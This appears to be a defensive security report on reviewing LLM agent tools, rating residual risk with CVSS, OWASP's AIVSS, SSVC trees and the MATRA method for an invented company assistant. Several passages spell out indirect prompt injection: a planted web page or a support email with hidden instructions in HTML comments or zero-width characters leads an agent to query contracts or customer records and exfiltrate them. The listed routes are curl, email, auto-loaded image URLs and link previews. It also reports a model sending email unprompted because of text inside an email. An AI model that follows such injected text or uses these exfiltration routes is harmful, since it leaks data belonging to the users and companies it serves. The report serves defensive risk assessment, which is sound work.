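# Security Review of LLM Agent Tools: Rating Residual Risk and Threat-Modelling Web and Internal Retrieval

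## What a security review of agent tools examines

An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that fetches a web page, searches a company's documents or sends an email. The tool platform is the software that connects the model to its tools, and it holds the credentials and permissions the tools run with.

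A company's security team reviews an agent's tools before the agent goes into use, and again when its tools or permissions change. The team works out what an attacker could gain through the agent, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. A named person then decides whether the company will accept the remaining risk. The method comes from ordinary software security, and most of it applies unchanged, except for the assumption that outside text is inert. Some tools, called retrieval components, bring outside text into the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output. That text can change what the agent does next.

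### How a tool call works

Suppose an employee asks an agent when a supplier's warehouse opens on Saturdays. The application sends the model the question and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI's interface inserts these definitions into the system message, which holds the application's standing instructions. The model then produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In this example, the call would request a web search for the warehouse's hours.

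Application code, not the model, runs the tools. It receives the call, performs the search and sends the model a new request containing the employee's question, the model's tool call and the search results. The model uses this longer text to produce either an answer or another call, perhaps to fetch the warehouse's page. The loop repeats as many times as the task requires.

Some tools run outside the company's own code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists web search and web fetch among the tools that Anthropic executes on its own servers, where one request can trigger several searches before the application receives any response. Where a tool runs determines where the company can add a check. The company's code can refuse to send an email because the model's request passes through it. Pages fetched by Anthropic's servers normally reach the model without passing through that code, so the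 company cannot screen them first.

The application labels each tool result it returns to the model. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* prescribes a message with the role "user" that contains the result in a block marked as a tool result, while OpenAI's chat format has a separate "tool" role. In both formats, a stranger's web page and an employee's question end up in one continuous text, and the model has to tell them apart by their labels.

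### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data; it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens so far. Training and labelling can add a distinction between instructions and data on top of this process, but David C thinks it quite possible that they will never remove the problem entirely.

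How well a given model keeps the distinction is measurable. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, defined a separation score:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here g is the model, which takes an instruction part and a data part. The task is s, the data is d, and x is a probe, a small extra request. D measures how much the model's output with the probe in the data differs from its output with the probe in the instructions, and E averages this difference over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero.

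Nobody can compute this separation directly for a real model, so the team built 9,160 test items, each containing a probe whose answer is easy to recognise in the output. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a business text, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has carried out the probe instead of analysing it. No model they tested achieved high separation, and rewording the prompts or fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are old now, so the scores are out of date, but the definition is still useful.

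To study the cause of prompt injection, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on models' internal activations. The training passages were identical across role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Text written in the style of a user still registered mostly as user text when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. So the label matters less than the style of the text, which its writer controls.

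Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content that the agent retrieves, which the agent then follows as if they came from its user. In a mild example from David C, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs. One candidate, without directly accessing that system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model approves it. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the term and demonstrated such attacks on applications built around models of the time.

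### The example assistant

A review needs a concrete system, so this report uses the example of an invented assistant that a company offers its employees for research and correspondence. The assistant has four tools.

| Tool | Whose permissions it uses | What it can reach | Who can write what comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The company's account with a search provider | Titles and extracts from the public web | Anyone who can publish a page |
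| Page fetch | A service account with no access to company systems | The full text of any public page | The page's owner, and anyone who can post on it |
| Internal document search | The employee's own read permissions | Every file on the shared drive and wiki that the employee can open | Colleagues with editing rights, and outsiders whose files staff have saved there |
| Send email | The employee's own mailbox, for sending only | Any address, inside or outside the company | Nobody: the tool returns a delivery status |

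The first two tools perform web retrieval, which means searching the public web and fetching pages from it. The third performs internal data access, which means searching and reading the organisation's own material. The assistant cannot read the employee's inbox or edit documents, and it keeps no memory between conversations. In the starting configuration, the only safeguards are the tool platform's logging of every call and the provider's training of the model against injection. No one approves emails before they are sent.

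The employee in the examples is an account manager, who can open customer contracts and price lists. The assistant's document search runs with the permissions of whoever is using it, so the employee's role affects the assistant's reach, which is everything a compromised agent could read, change or send with its tools and permissions. The same assistant would have a smaller reach if a warehouse clerk were using it.

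### Questions at intake

Many reviews start with a questionnaire. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), has seven questions. The right-hand column lists the answers for the example assistant.

| Area | What Google asks | Example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authorization | Does the agent have its own identity, with credentials scoped to what it needs? | No: two tools act as the employee |
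| Observability | Does it keep a clear record of actions, inputs and outputs? | Yes |
| User control | Do people oversee actions on critical systems and sensitive data? | No |
| Built-in model safety | Does the model have safeguards against injection and harmful output? | Yes |
| In-tool guardrails | Do policies prevent misuse of data and systems? | No |
| Input and output screening | Does it check requests for attacks and clean its responses? | No |
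| Testing | Has the team tested it with injection attacks? | Not yet |

The review's report sorts the seven areas into mitigations in place and mitigations that need consideration, and assesses them against two risks, rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. A rogue action is an operation that departs from the user's intent because of an attack or the model's own error. Sensitive data disclosure is the release of private or confidential information to people not entitled to it. Security teams call this exfiltration when the data leaves the organisation.

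Google offers the questionnaire as a way to start conversations, and it serves that purpose. For the example assistant, it immediately shows that email is sent without approval. But it doesn't weight the answers, so the log, which would only record a leak, counts as much as an approval step that might prevent one. The seven questions also don't cover who can write to the sources the agent reads. The reviewer has to add that question, because write access to those sources determines who can attempt an injection.

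### From assets to controls

The review itself starts after intake. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, from a non-profit body for software security, reduces the work to four questions about what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond and whether the response was good enough. In practice, a team answers them in seven steps: listing the assets, drawing the data flows, marking the trust boundaries, naming the threats, listing the controls, rating the remaining risk and making a decision. The first five steps produce a threat model, a written account of what the team is protecting, from whom, how an attacker could reach it and which controls are in place.

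Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* starts with assets, including intangible ones such as customer trust as well as data and hardware. For AI systems, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds the integrity of prompts and of the agent's actions, and recommends writing down early what the system must never do. The example assistant's main assets are the contracts, the price lists and the ability to send email in the account manager's name. "Never send a contract outside the company" would be a sensible rule to record at this point. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment method for agents, starts with a diagram of the data flows and uses it to identify the assets. The order probably matters little, since a team that draws the flows will usually find an asset it had missed.

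A data-flow diagram shows each component, each data store and each movement of text between them. In the example assistant, the employee's request, search results, page text and document passages flow into the context. The outward flows are easier to overlook, apart from email. The assistant sends search queries to the search provider and page requests to whoever runs the website, and either could include a few words of a contract. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the whole context goes there too.

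A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties trusted to different degrees. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, divides one system into eight zones and treats every flow between zones as a potential attack path, while assuming that flows within a zone are secure. That assumption needs care with an agent, because the example assistant's context is a single place on the diagram but holds text from the employee, colleagues and strangers, with no reliable separation between them. The team therefore has to draw its boundaries where text enters the context and where tool calls leave it. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, draws the outgoing boundary in the same place and advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted code generator and validate its output before anything executes it. On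 the incoming side, the survey contrasts hostile web content with vetted, access-controlled collections. The company's shared drive fits neither description well, because it has access controls but also holds files sent in by suppliers.

The team identifies threats by asking who could send what across each boundary. Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds of adversary: an outsider with no special access, someone who controls content the agent will read, a supplier of compromised components, an insider, and an attacker who has taken over a connected service. Published lists, such as the Top 10 for agentic applications from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), help the team remember threats it might otherwise miss. A useful threat description is specific enough to rate. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), guidance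 from the US standards institute NIST, builds each risk scenario from an asset, a threat, a vulnerability and an impact. In one such scenario for the example assistant, a stranger publishes a page containing instructions. The assistant fetches the page during the account manager's research, follows the instructions, searches for contracts and emails them to the stranger.

Some threats involve no attacker. Zverev and colleagues set up a simulated email client in which the user asked only for a summary. One of the emails contained a request to confirm receipt, and the model called the function that sends email. Van hamme and colleagues recommend that teams assess such accidents as rigorously as attacks.

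Next the team lists the controls and links each one to a flow it affects. Some controls make a successful injection less likely, such as training the model, marking outside text as data, and filtering. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction without limit. Testing a control only against fixed attacks provides weak evidence that it works, because this leaves out adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence. Other controls restrict what follows a successful injection, such as a list of permitted recipients or narrower permissions. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies uses an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. Logs neither prevent an injection nor restrict its effects, but they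 can help end an attack sooner. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several tries, and failed tool calls may reveal the early ones.

### Rating what remains, and deciding

Rating depends on five terms that are easy to run together.

- **Impact** is the harm if a scenario happens. If the example assistant emails a customer's contract to a competitor, the company cannot get it back, and it may lose the customer.
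- **Likelihood** is the chance that the scenario happens in a given deployment over a given period. For the example assistant, it depends on how often account managers' research leads to pages that carry hostile instructions, and on how often the model follows them.
- **Severity** is how bad a weakness is in itself, as distinct from how likely a harm is in one deployment. The example assistant's email tool accepts any recipient, and that weakness is equally severe whether or not anyone ever attacks the company.
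- **Inherent risk** is the risk before controls are counted; NIST's *Inherent Risk* entry defines it as the risk in the absence of focused action by management. For the example assistant, it is the risk of losing contracts with the four tools connected, no log and a model without training against injection.
- **Residual risk** is what remains once the controls in place are counted. If the company made account managers approve every outside email, the example assistant's residual risk would include the day somebody approves one without reading it.

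Only controls already in place reduce residual risk. One definition in NIST's *residual risk* entry covers only what remains after an organisation has documented and performed its responses to a risk, so an approval step planned for next quarter does not lower the example assistant's residual risk today.

Teams commonly combine likelihood and impact into one rating per scenario. Microsoft objects to multiplying them for very large systems, where a one-in-a-million failure can occur thousands of times a day. It would set priority by impact alone and use likelihood to shape the response. The objection is weaker for an assistant inside one company, which has far fewer interactions, but a low likelihood rating is still worth rechecking when the harm is irreversible.

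The team compares the residual risk with the amount of risk the organisation's leaders have said they will tolerate. It can then add controls and rate again, remove a tool, or refer the matter for risk acceptance, which is a named person's recorded decision to operate with a stated residual risk. The residual-risk record is the document entry that states the risk, its evidence, its owner and the date of its next review. Refusal must also be a real option. David C writes that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice rules out the example assistant in its current form, because it can open customer contracts.

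Security specialists rate residual risk in four main ways. One is to score each weakness by its own properties on a common scale, so that different teams can compare scores. Another is to rate whole attack scenarios in one deployment by likelihood and impact, as Van hamme and colleagues do. A third, close to David C's view, is to assume that injection will sometimes succeed and rate the agent by what it can reach. The fourth is to test the agent and use the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, as the main evidence of likelihood.

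## Scoring each weakness: CVSS and its extension for agents

Security teams usually know of more weaknesses than they can fix at once, and a common severity scale helps them decide which to fix first. *SkillVetBench* (2026), an evaluation of the shareable "skills" that extend open-source agents, uses the standard scale, CVSS, because security teams already build its scores into their tickets, repair deadlines and gating policies. With scores on the same scale, teams can rank a weakness in an agent tool alongside a flaw in the payroll system. Every product team can also apply the same release rule, such as "nothing rated Critical goes live", without debating it again for each agent.

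Supporters of a scale for agents want to extend CVSS so that teams don't have to learn new terminology. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* makes this argument. Lakera is a security vendor whose staff contributed to the new scale.

### What a CVSS score measures

The standard scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies version 4.0. An assessor answers eleven questions, called base metrics, about a weakness, and the answers produce a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

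Five of the questions concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether they must defeat a built-in protection, whether the attack depends on particular deployment conditions, what privileges they need, and whether a user has to do something. The other six concern harm. The assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Low or None, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems", meaning any other systems the attack harms.

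The line between the vulnerable system and subsequent systems matters a great deal when scoring an agent. FIRST counts a component as part of the vulnerable system if it serves only that system, as with a database that only a smart speaker uses. A company's shared drive serves everyone, so it's a subsequent system even when an agent can search it. OWASP tells assessors to judge subsequent impact by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, its delegated permissions and its messages to other agents. If the assessor follows that advice, the subsequent impact score reflects the agent's reach.

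The scores come from expert rankings. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets of similar severity, asked experts to compare the sets, and put them in order. Experts also chose the boundaries between severity bands, and FIRST then spread the sets across the scores available in each band. A 9.4 is therefore more severe than an 8.7 in the experts' judgement, but the 0.7 gap doesn't measure an amount of harm.

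A base score also assumes a reasonable worst case across all the places where the software might run. Companies can adjust it with threat metrics, which record whether anyone is exploiting the weakness, and environmental metrics, which record local conditions. If a service normally runs with administrator rights but one company runs it with fewer, that company can lower the impact ratings. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends these adjustments, which each company makes itself because the US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes only base assessments. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that a base score measures severity and should not be the sole basis for assessing risk.

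CVSS poses a further problem for agents because it was designed for flaws in code. *SkillVetBench* reports CVSS scores of 1.84 for data exposure and 2.30 for supply-chain weaknesses in agent skills, both in the Low band. It still rates both as suspicious because the danger lay in what the skill's instructions could lead an agent to do, such as sending data out.

### How AIVSS adds the agent to the score

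OWASP's answer is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which it unveiled in November 2025. SANS, a security training organisation, reported at the time that Ken Huang, who chairs the project, said CVSS could not measure the non-deterministic nature of agents. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). It still appears to be the latest version, although *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), a short blog summary of the launch, gave 2026 as the expected year for version 1.0.

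AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

Ten factors determine the uplift, and the assessor scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows the example assistant's scores in its starting configuration.

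| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Example assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only on non-critical or sandboxed paths | Acts alone in production | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud or database control | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for retrieval and answers | Natural language drives planning and tool use | 1 |
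| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Fixed rules | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs, hidden reasoning | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 0.5 |
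| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example per tool | Takes on roles while running | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex networks of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |

The example assistant's factors add up to 6.0, though some of the scores are debatable. For example, its email tool is not tightly limited, since it accepts any address, but it gives the assistant far less power than control of a cloud account would.

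The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the difference between 10 and the CVSS score. The factors determine what fraction of that difference the uplift adds, so the score can never exceed 10. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the CVSS severity bands to rate it.

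The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, reasoning that an injection is ordinary language that needs no compiling, and that AI systems can increasingly turn a published description into a working attack.

The mitigation factor can lower the score to account for controls. It is 1.00 for absent or ineffective controls, 0.83 for controls that are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks, and 0.67 for controls that a team has validated and can enforce consistently. The default is 1.00.

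OWASP works through ten cases, one for each of its core agent risks. In the tool-misuse case, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an internet-facing agent that can use the company's internal code-generation tools, and the agent infects internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4. Eight factors score 1, while persistence and self-modification each score 0.5, for a sum of 9.0. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52, and the final score is 9.9. OWASP's published score assumes no mitigation. Partial mitigation would lower it to 8.2 (High), and strong mitigation to 6.6 (Medium).

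### An injection finding for the example assistant

Suppose testers confirm that a stranger's web page can make the example assistant email out customer contracts. The attacker works over the internet and needs no account or unusual deployment conditions. Attack complexity is High because the attacker must get past the model provider's training against injection. The account manager has to request the research, which could be scored as active user interaction. However, FIRST's example of a doctored website falls under passive interaction, and scoring it that way would raise the score slightly.

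Leaking the contracts rates High for confidentiality, and the attacker's ability to send email in the account manager's name rates High for integrity. Availability is unaffected. If the reviewer treats the assistant and everything it can open as a single system, there is no impact on subsequent systems. OWASP gives the same set of answers a CVSS score of 7.4 in a case about a deepfaked identity.

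The uplift is 2.6 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 1.51, which makes the AIVSS score 8.9. That is the top of the High band, so a small change in scoring can make the finding Critical. Scoring the tools factor at 1 instead of 0.5 produces 9.0, which is Critical. So does a threat multiplier of 1.00, which would be correct if attackers were already using the technique. The release would depend on half a point in the tools factor for the email tool if a gate blocked Critical findings. How often independent scorers agree on such points is an empirical question.

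Critical is probably the better rating here because of where the system boundary falls. The shared drive serves the whole company, so under FIRST's definition the lost contracts belong to a subsequent system, and recording that loss as well would raise the base score. It could rise to at most 9.4, since the tool-misuse case is at least as severe on every metric, but a base score of 7.5 would already make the finding Critical. The simpler 8.9 is still useful for seeing how the formula responds to controls.

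### How the score responds to controls

A team can record a control by changing the factors, the mitigation factor or the CVSS score itself, and the choice greatly affects the result.

Changing the factors has little effect on the final score of a severe weakness. Lowering one factor from 1 to 0 reduces the final score by only about 0.06 when the CVSS score is 9.4, compared with about 0.77 when it is 2.1. If the company in the tool-misuse case required a person to approve every action, which is one of the strongest restrictions anyone can place on an agent, the autonomy factor would fall to 0 but the reported score would still round to 9.9.

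The example assistant lies between these extremes. Requiring approval for emails that leave the company would lower its autonomy factor to 0.5 and its score from 8.9 to 8.8. Removing the email tool and letting the assistant fetch only addresses that its own search has returned would lower the tools factor to 0 and the autonomy factor to 0.5, but with the CVSS score left at 7.4, the result would still be 8.7.

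That would describe the change poorly, since the attacker could now extract very little. The reviewer should also rescore the CVSS metrics. With confidentiality and integrity both at Low and everything else unchanged, OWASP gives a CVSS score of 2.1, and the AIVSS score drops to 5.9. Almost all of the improvement comes from the rescoring. A team that updates the ten factors after a redesign but keeps the old CVSS score will wrongly conclude that the redesign achieved almost nothing.

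OWASP's own advice covers the opposite situation, in which the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score. In its goal-manipulation case, an attacker gradually shifts the aims of a long-running assistant, and a CVSS score of 2.1 becomes an AIVSS score of 7.1. OWASP advises constraining the agent by reducing its autonomy, restricting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because patching the technical flaw would barely change the score. By the formula, if the assistant had no memory and a person approved its actions, the factor sum would fall from 6.5 to 5.0 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 5.9.

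The mitigation factor, by contrast, scales the whole score. It cannot fall below 0.67, so controls can reduce the score by at most a third. OWASP justifies this floor by arguing that agents behave unpredictably, so even validated controls cannot cover everything they might do. It calls the value provisional, because the framework's designers chose it by consensus, and expects to adjust it once organisations report how well their controls work.

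The defence is reasonable for a filter or for model training, which an attacker may get around, but weaker for a control that removes a capability. If the tool platform rejects every email to an outside address, the model's unpredictability does not affect whether a contract can leave by email. The formula would still lower an unmitigated score of 9.9 only to 6.6, unless the reviewer also rescored the CVSS metrics.

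The three fixed values also affect release gates. No score can exceed 10 before mitigation, so a "strong" rating lowers every finding to 6.7 or less, which is Medium at worst. A "partial" rating lowers every finding to 8.3 or less, so a finding can be Critical only if the assessor has given no credit for mitigation. If the gate is set at High, a "strong" rating lets any finding through, regardless of the other inputs. Anyone who relies on such a gate should ask for the test results that support the "strong" rating.

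OWASP's definition of partial mitigation includes controls that nobody has validated against realistic attacks, but its default rule is to use 1.00 unless assessors can demonstrate effective, validated mitigations. An untested filter could therefore receive a 17% reduction under the definition and none under the default rule. The stricter reading is safer because an untested control is no evidence that the risk has fallen.

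Reviewers can also mistakenly count the same control twice. The provider's training against injection already raised the attack complexity in the example assistant's CVSS score. Counting that training again as partial mitigation would wrongly lower the result from 8.9 to 7.4. A workable rule is to rescore the CVSS metrics when a control removes a capability, apply the mitigation factor when it makes an attack less likely to succeed, and record where each control was counted.

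### How well the scores sort findings

A common scale needs to separate urgent findings from minor ones, and AIVSS does this less well than CVSS. Across OWASP's ten cases, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. The AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP chose the cases to illustrate serious risks and assumed no mitigation, so scores for a real list of findings would probably spread out more, but the formula itself causes much of the clustering at the high end.

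For the example assistant, whose factor sum is 6.0, the uplift always closes about 58% of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. No unmitigated finding can score below 5.9, and any with a CVSS score of 2.8 or more is rated High or Critical. If a team scores the factors once for the whole assistant and keeps the threat multiplier constant, its findings stay in CVSS order, with smaller gaps between their scores. However, OWASP intends assessors to review the factors for each weakness, and in its worked cases it gives 0 to factors that are irrelevant to the attack.

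The reordering in those cases is sometimes slight. The cascading-failures case has a lower CVSS score than the identity-impersonation case, 7.1 against 7.4, but a higher AIVSS score, 9.4 against 9.3. Under OWASP's guidance, a team should ignore that difference. The scores are ordinal, meaning they give an order but don't measure distances, so OWASP tells assessors never to average them across findings and to treat all scores within a severity band as equal. It still considers a difference meaningful if it crosses a band boundary, as the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 does.

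The guidance is sound, but it is not fully consistent with the formula. Subtracting a score from 10, or multiplying it by 0.67, assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. CVSS does not support that assumption, because FIRST built its scores from rankings. The AIVSS result is best read as a structured expert judgement with a band attached, and its decimal place should not influence decisions.

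Scores from different versions of AIVSS are not comparable either. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the agentic score, so the agent's characteristics could lower the score of a severe weakness. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, used that version and gave a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 a score of 6.3 in one configuration. That result implies a factor sum of 4.0. With the same inputs, version 0.8 would give 9.3, moving the threat from Medium to Critical even though the system had not changed. A report therefore needs to include the version number, CVSS answers and factor scores with each score, and OWASP provides a report format that can hold them.

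### A decision tree in place of a number

Teams can also set repair priorities without calculating a score. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses decision trees instead. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is a draft tree for agents. It has three questions, each with three possible answers.

- **Exploitation:** is there no public exploit, a public or well-known method of attack, or reliable evidence of real attacks?
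- **Agentic impact level:** is the agent a copilot, which works under human oversight and cannot run code, a specialist with significant autonomy in one domain, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems and change its own logic?
- **Systemic impact:** would a compromise remain contained, disrupt a major business function, or threaten the whole organisation or public safety?

Of the 27 combinations, one leads to "defer", seven to "scheduled", eleven to "out-of-cycle" and eight to "immediate". In ordinary SSVC practice, a scheduled repair waits for regular maintenance, while an out-of-cycle repair happens sooner.

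The injection finding uses a well-known method of attack. The example assistant counts as a specialist because it sends email without approval, even though it cannot run code. Losing customer contracts would cause moderate financial loss and damage the company's reputation, which fits the middle level of systemic impact. The outcome is "out-of-cycle", but it would become "immediate" if attackers were already using the technique.

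If the company required human approval for the assistant's emails, the assistant would arguably become a copilot and the tree's outcome would move to "scheduled". In AIVSS, approval for outside emails changed the score by only a tenth of a point. The tree's outcome is also easier to challenge, because a manager can point to the answer that seems wrong. But the tree is coarse. A company assistant that drafts and sends email and one that edits the company's financial records could both count as specialists, and only the systemic-impact answer would distinguish them.

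OWASP presents the tree as a complement to AIVSS, whose severity band informs the priority that the tree assigns. The draft is unfinished, and its introduction is still a placeholder. None of the tree's three questions covers how well the existing controls work, so adding a filter that stopped most injections would leave all three answers unchanged. A team can use the outcomes to decide how quickly to act on a weakness, but a manager deciding whether to operate the assistant needs to know how likely the loss of a contract is with the current controls in place.

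## Rating attack scenarios in one deployment

The company's chance of losing a contract depends on the deployment as well as the weakness. The example assistant's unrestricted email tool can cost the company more when an account manager uses it than when a warehouse clerk does, but the base severity score is the same for both.

Reviewers who rate scenarios assign risk to a sequence of events in one system: somebody does something, the agent responds and the company loses something. They start from the loss and work backwards to the ways it could happen. The sales director can then say what a leaked contract would cost without knowing anything about prompt injection, and the security team can set aside weaknesses that lead to no serious loss. However, the team has to repeat the analysis for every deployment.

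### NIST's method

Most of this approach comes from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30), issued for US federal agencies in 2012. NIST notes that a vulnerability's severity generally depends on its context, and recommends writing threat scenarios, which are time-ordered series of events that end in harm. One reason is that attackers can reach some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others. The example assistant's unrestricted email tool is one of these, since a stranger can use it only after an injection has worked.

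To estimate likelihood, assessors judge how likely someone is to attempt the attack within a stated period and how likely an attempt is to cause harm, then combine the two judgements using a table. *Fixing NIST 800-30*, from the FAIR Institute, which backs a rival method, equates the first judgement with that method's "threat event frequency", a clearer name for it. The results are scores that assessors assign from whatever evidence, experience and judgement they have, not probabilities in the statistical sense.

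### How MATRA rates a scenario

Van hamme and colleagues adapted NIST's method for agents and demonstrated the result, MATRA, on OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep long-term memory. In their invented deployment, a solo developer runs an online booking platform and instructs the agent through Telegram. The agent also answers customer support emails and can query the live database, which the website, the payment system and the reports share.

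The analyst begins with a data-flow diagram and lists the seven assets it shows. The analyst then chooses threat sources, the people or accidents that could cause harm. People are included only if they have a credible motive and a way in, and accidents only if they could realistically happen. Four sources remain: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident.

The system's owner then rates the harm to the business if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means limited harm and a quick recovery. Moderate means noticeable harm that takes effort and extra resources to repair. High means major disruption or loss, with a slow or perhaps impossible recovery. These ratings produced nine impact scenarios for OpenClaw, eight of them High.

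For each scenario, the analyst draws an attack tree, which Bruce Schneier described in 1999. The root is the harm, and the level below it lists the objectives an attacker must achieve. The next level lists the techniques that could achieve each objective, and the bottom level lists the attack vectors, which are the concrete routes in this system. For example, "indirect prompt injection" is a technique, and "indirect prompt injection through a support email" is a vector. The analyst takes techniques from published catalogues, such as OWASP's, and keeps only the vectors that the architecture allows.

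Rating starts at the vectors. Capability fit compares the attacker's technical ability with the skill the vector requires:

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs Low skill | Vector needs Moderate skill | Vector needs High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

The analyst also rates residual success likelihood, the chance that the vector works against the controls already in place. With no relevant control, it is High. A second table combines the two ratings into the vector's likelihood:

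| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The likelihood of the whole scenario then follows from a simple rule:

scenario likelihood = lowest, across objectives, of (highest vector likelihood within each objective)

The rule takes the highest rating within an objective because an attacker will choose the easiest route. It takes the lowest across objectives because all of them must succeed, so the hardest one limits the attack. A last table turns likelihood and impact into risk:

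| Scenario likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |

A 3 can therefore mean an unlikely disaster or a frequent nuisance, and anyone reporting the number should give both ratings with it.

### A customer who steals other customers' records

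In the main worked case, a malicious customer with Low capability wants other customers' personal details and booking records. The customer sends a support email whose attachment contains hidden instructions, perhaps in an HTML comment or zero-width characters. When the agent processes the email, the instructions direct it to query the database and send out the results. The whole attack can happen in one agent turn.

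The attacker must both manipulate the model and get the data out. Van hamme and colleagues rate manipulation High throughout, because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails. To get the data out, the agent can run curl, a command that sends data to a web address, or send an email. It can also put the records in the address of an image in its Telegram reply, which sends them to the attacker's server when the developer's app automatically loads the image. An ordinary link rates slightly lower because the developer has to click it, although PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* warns that link previews can remove the need for a click.

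With the default settings, the risk is 9. The developer could run the agent's commands in a container without network access, which would block curl. But the messaging tool runs outside the container, so the email and image routes would stay open and the risk would still be 9. According to the published analysis, the risk falls to 3 if the developer also restricts who can receive emails and removes or rewrites data-carrying links in the agent's replies.

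Both 9s follow from the tables if the attack requires no more than Moderate skill. Whether the 3 follows depends on how much skill the analyst thinks the exfiltration routes require.

| Configuration | Published risk | Recomputed, if exfiltration needs Moderate skill | Recomputed, if exfiltration needs Low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Container without network access | 9 | 9 | 9 |
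| Container, restricted recipients and sanitised links | 3 | 3 | 6 |

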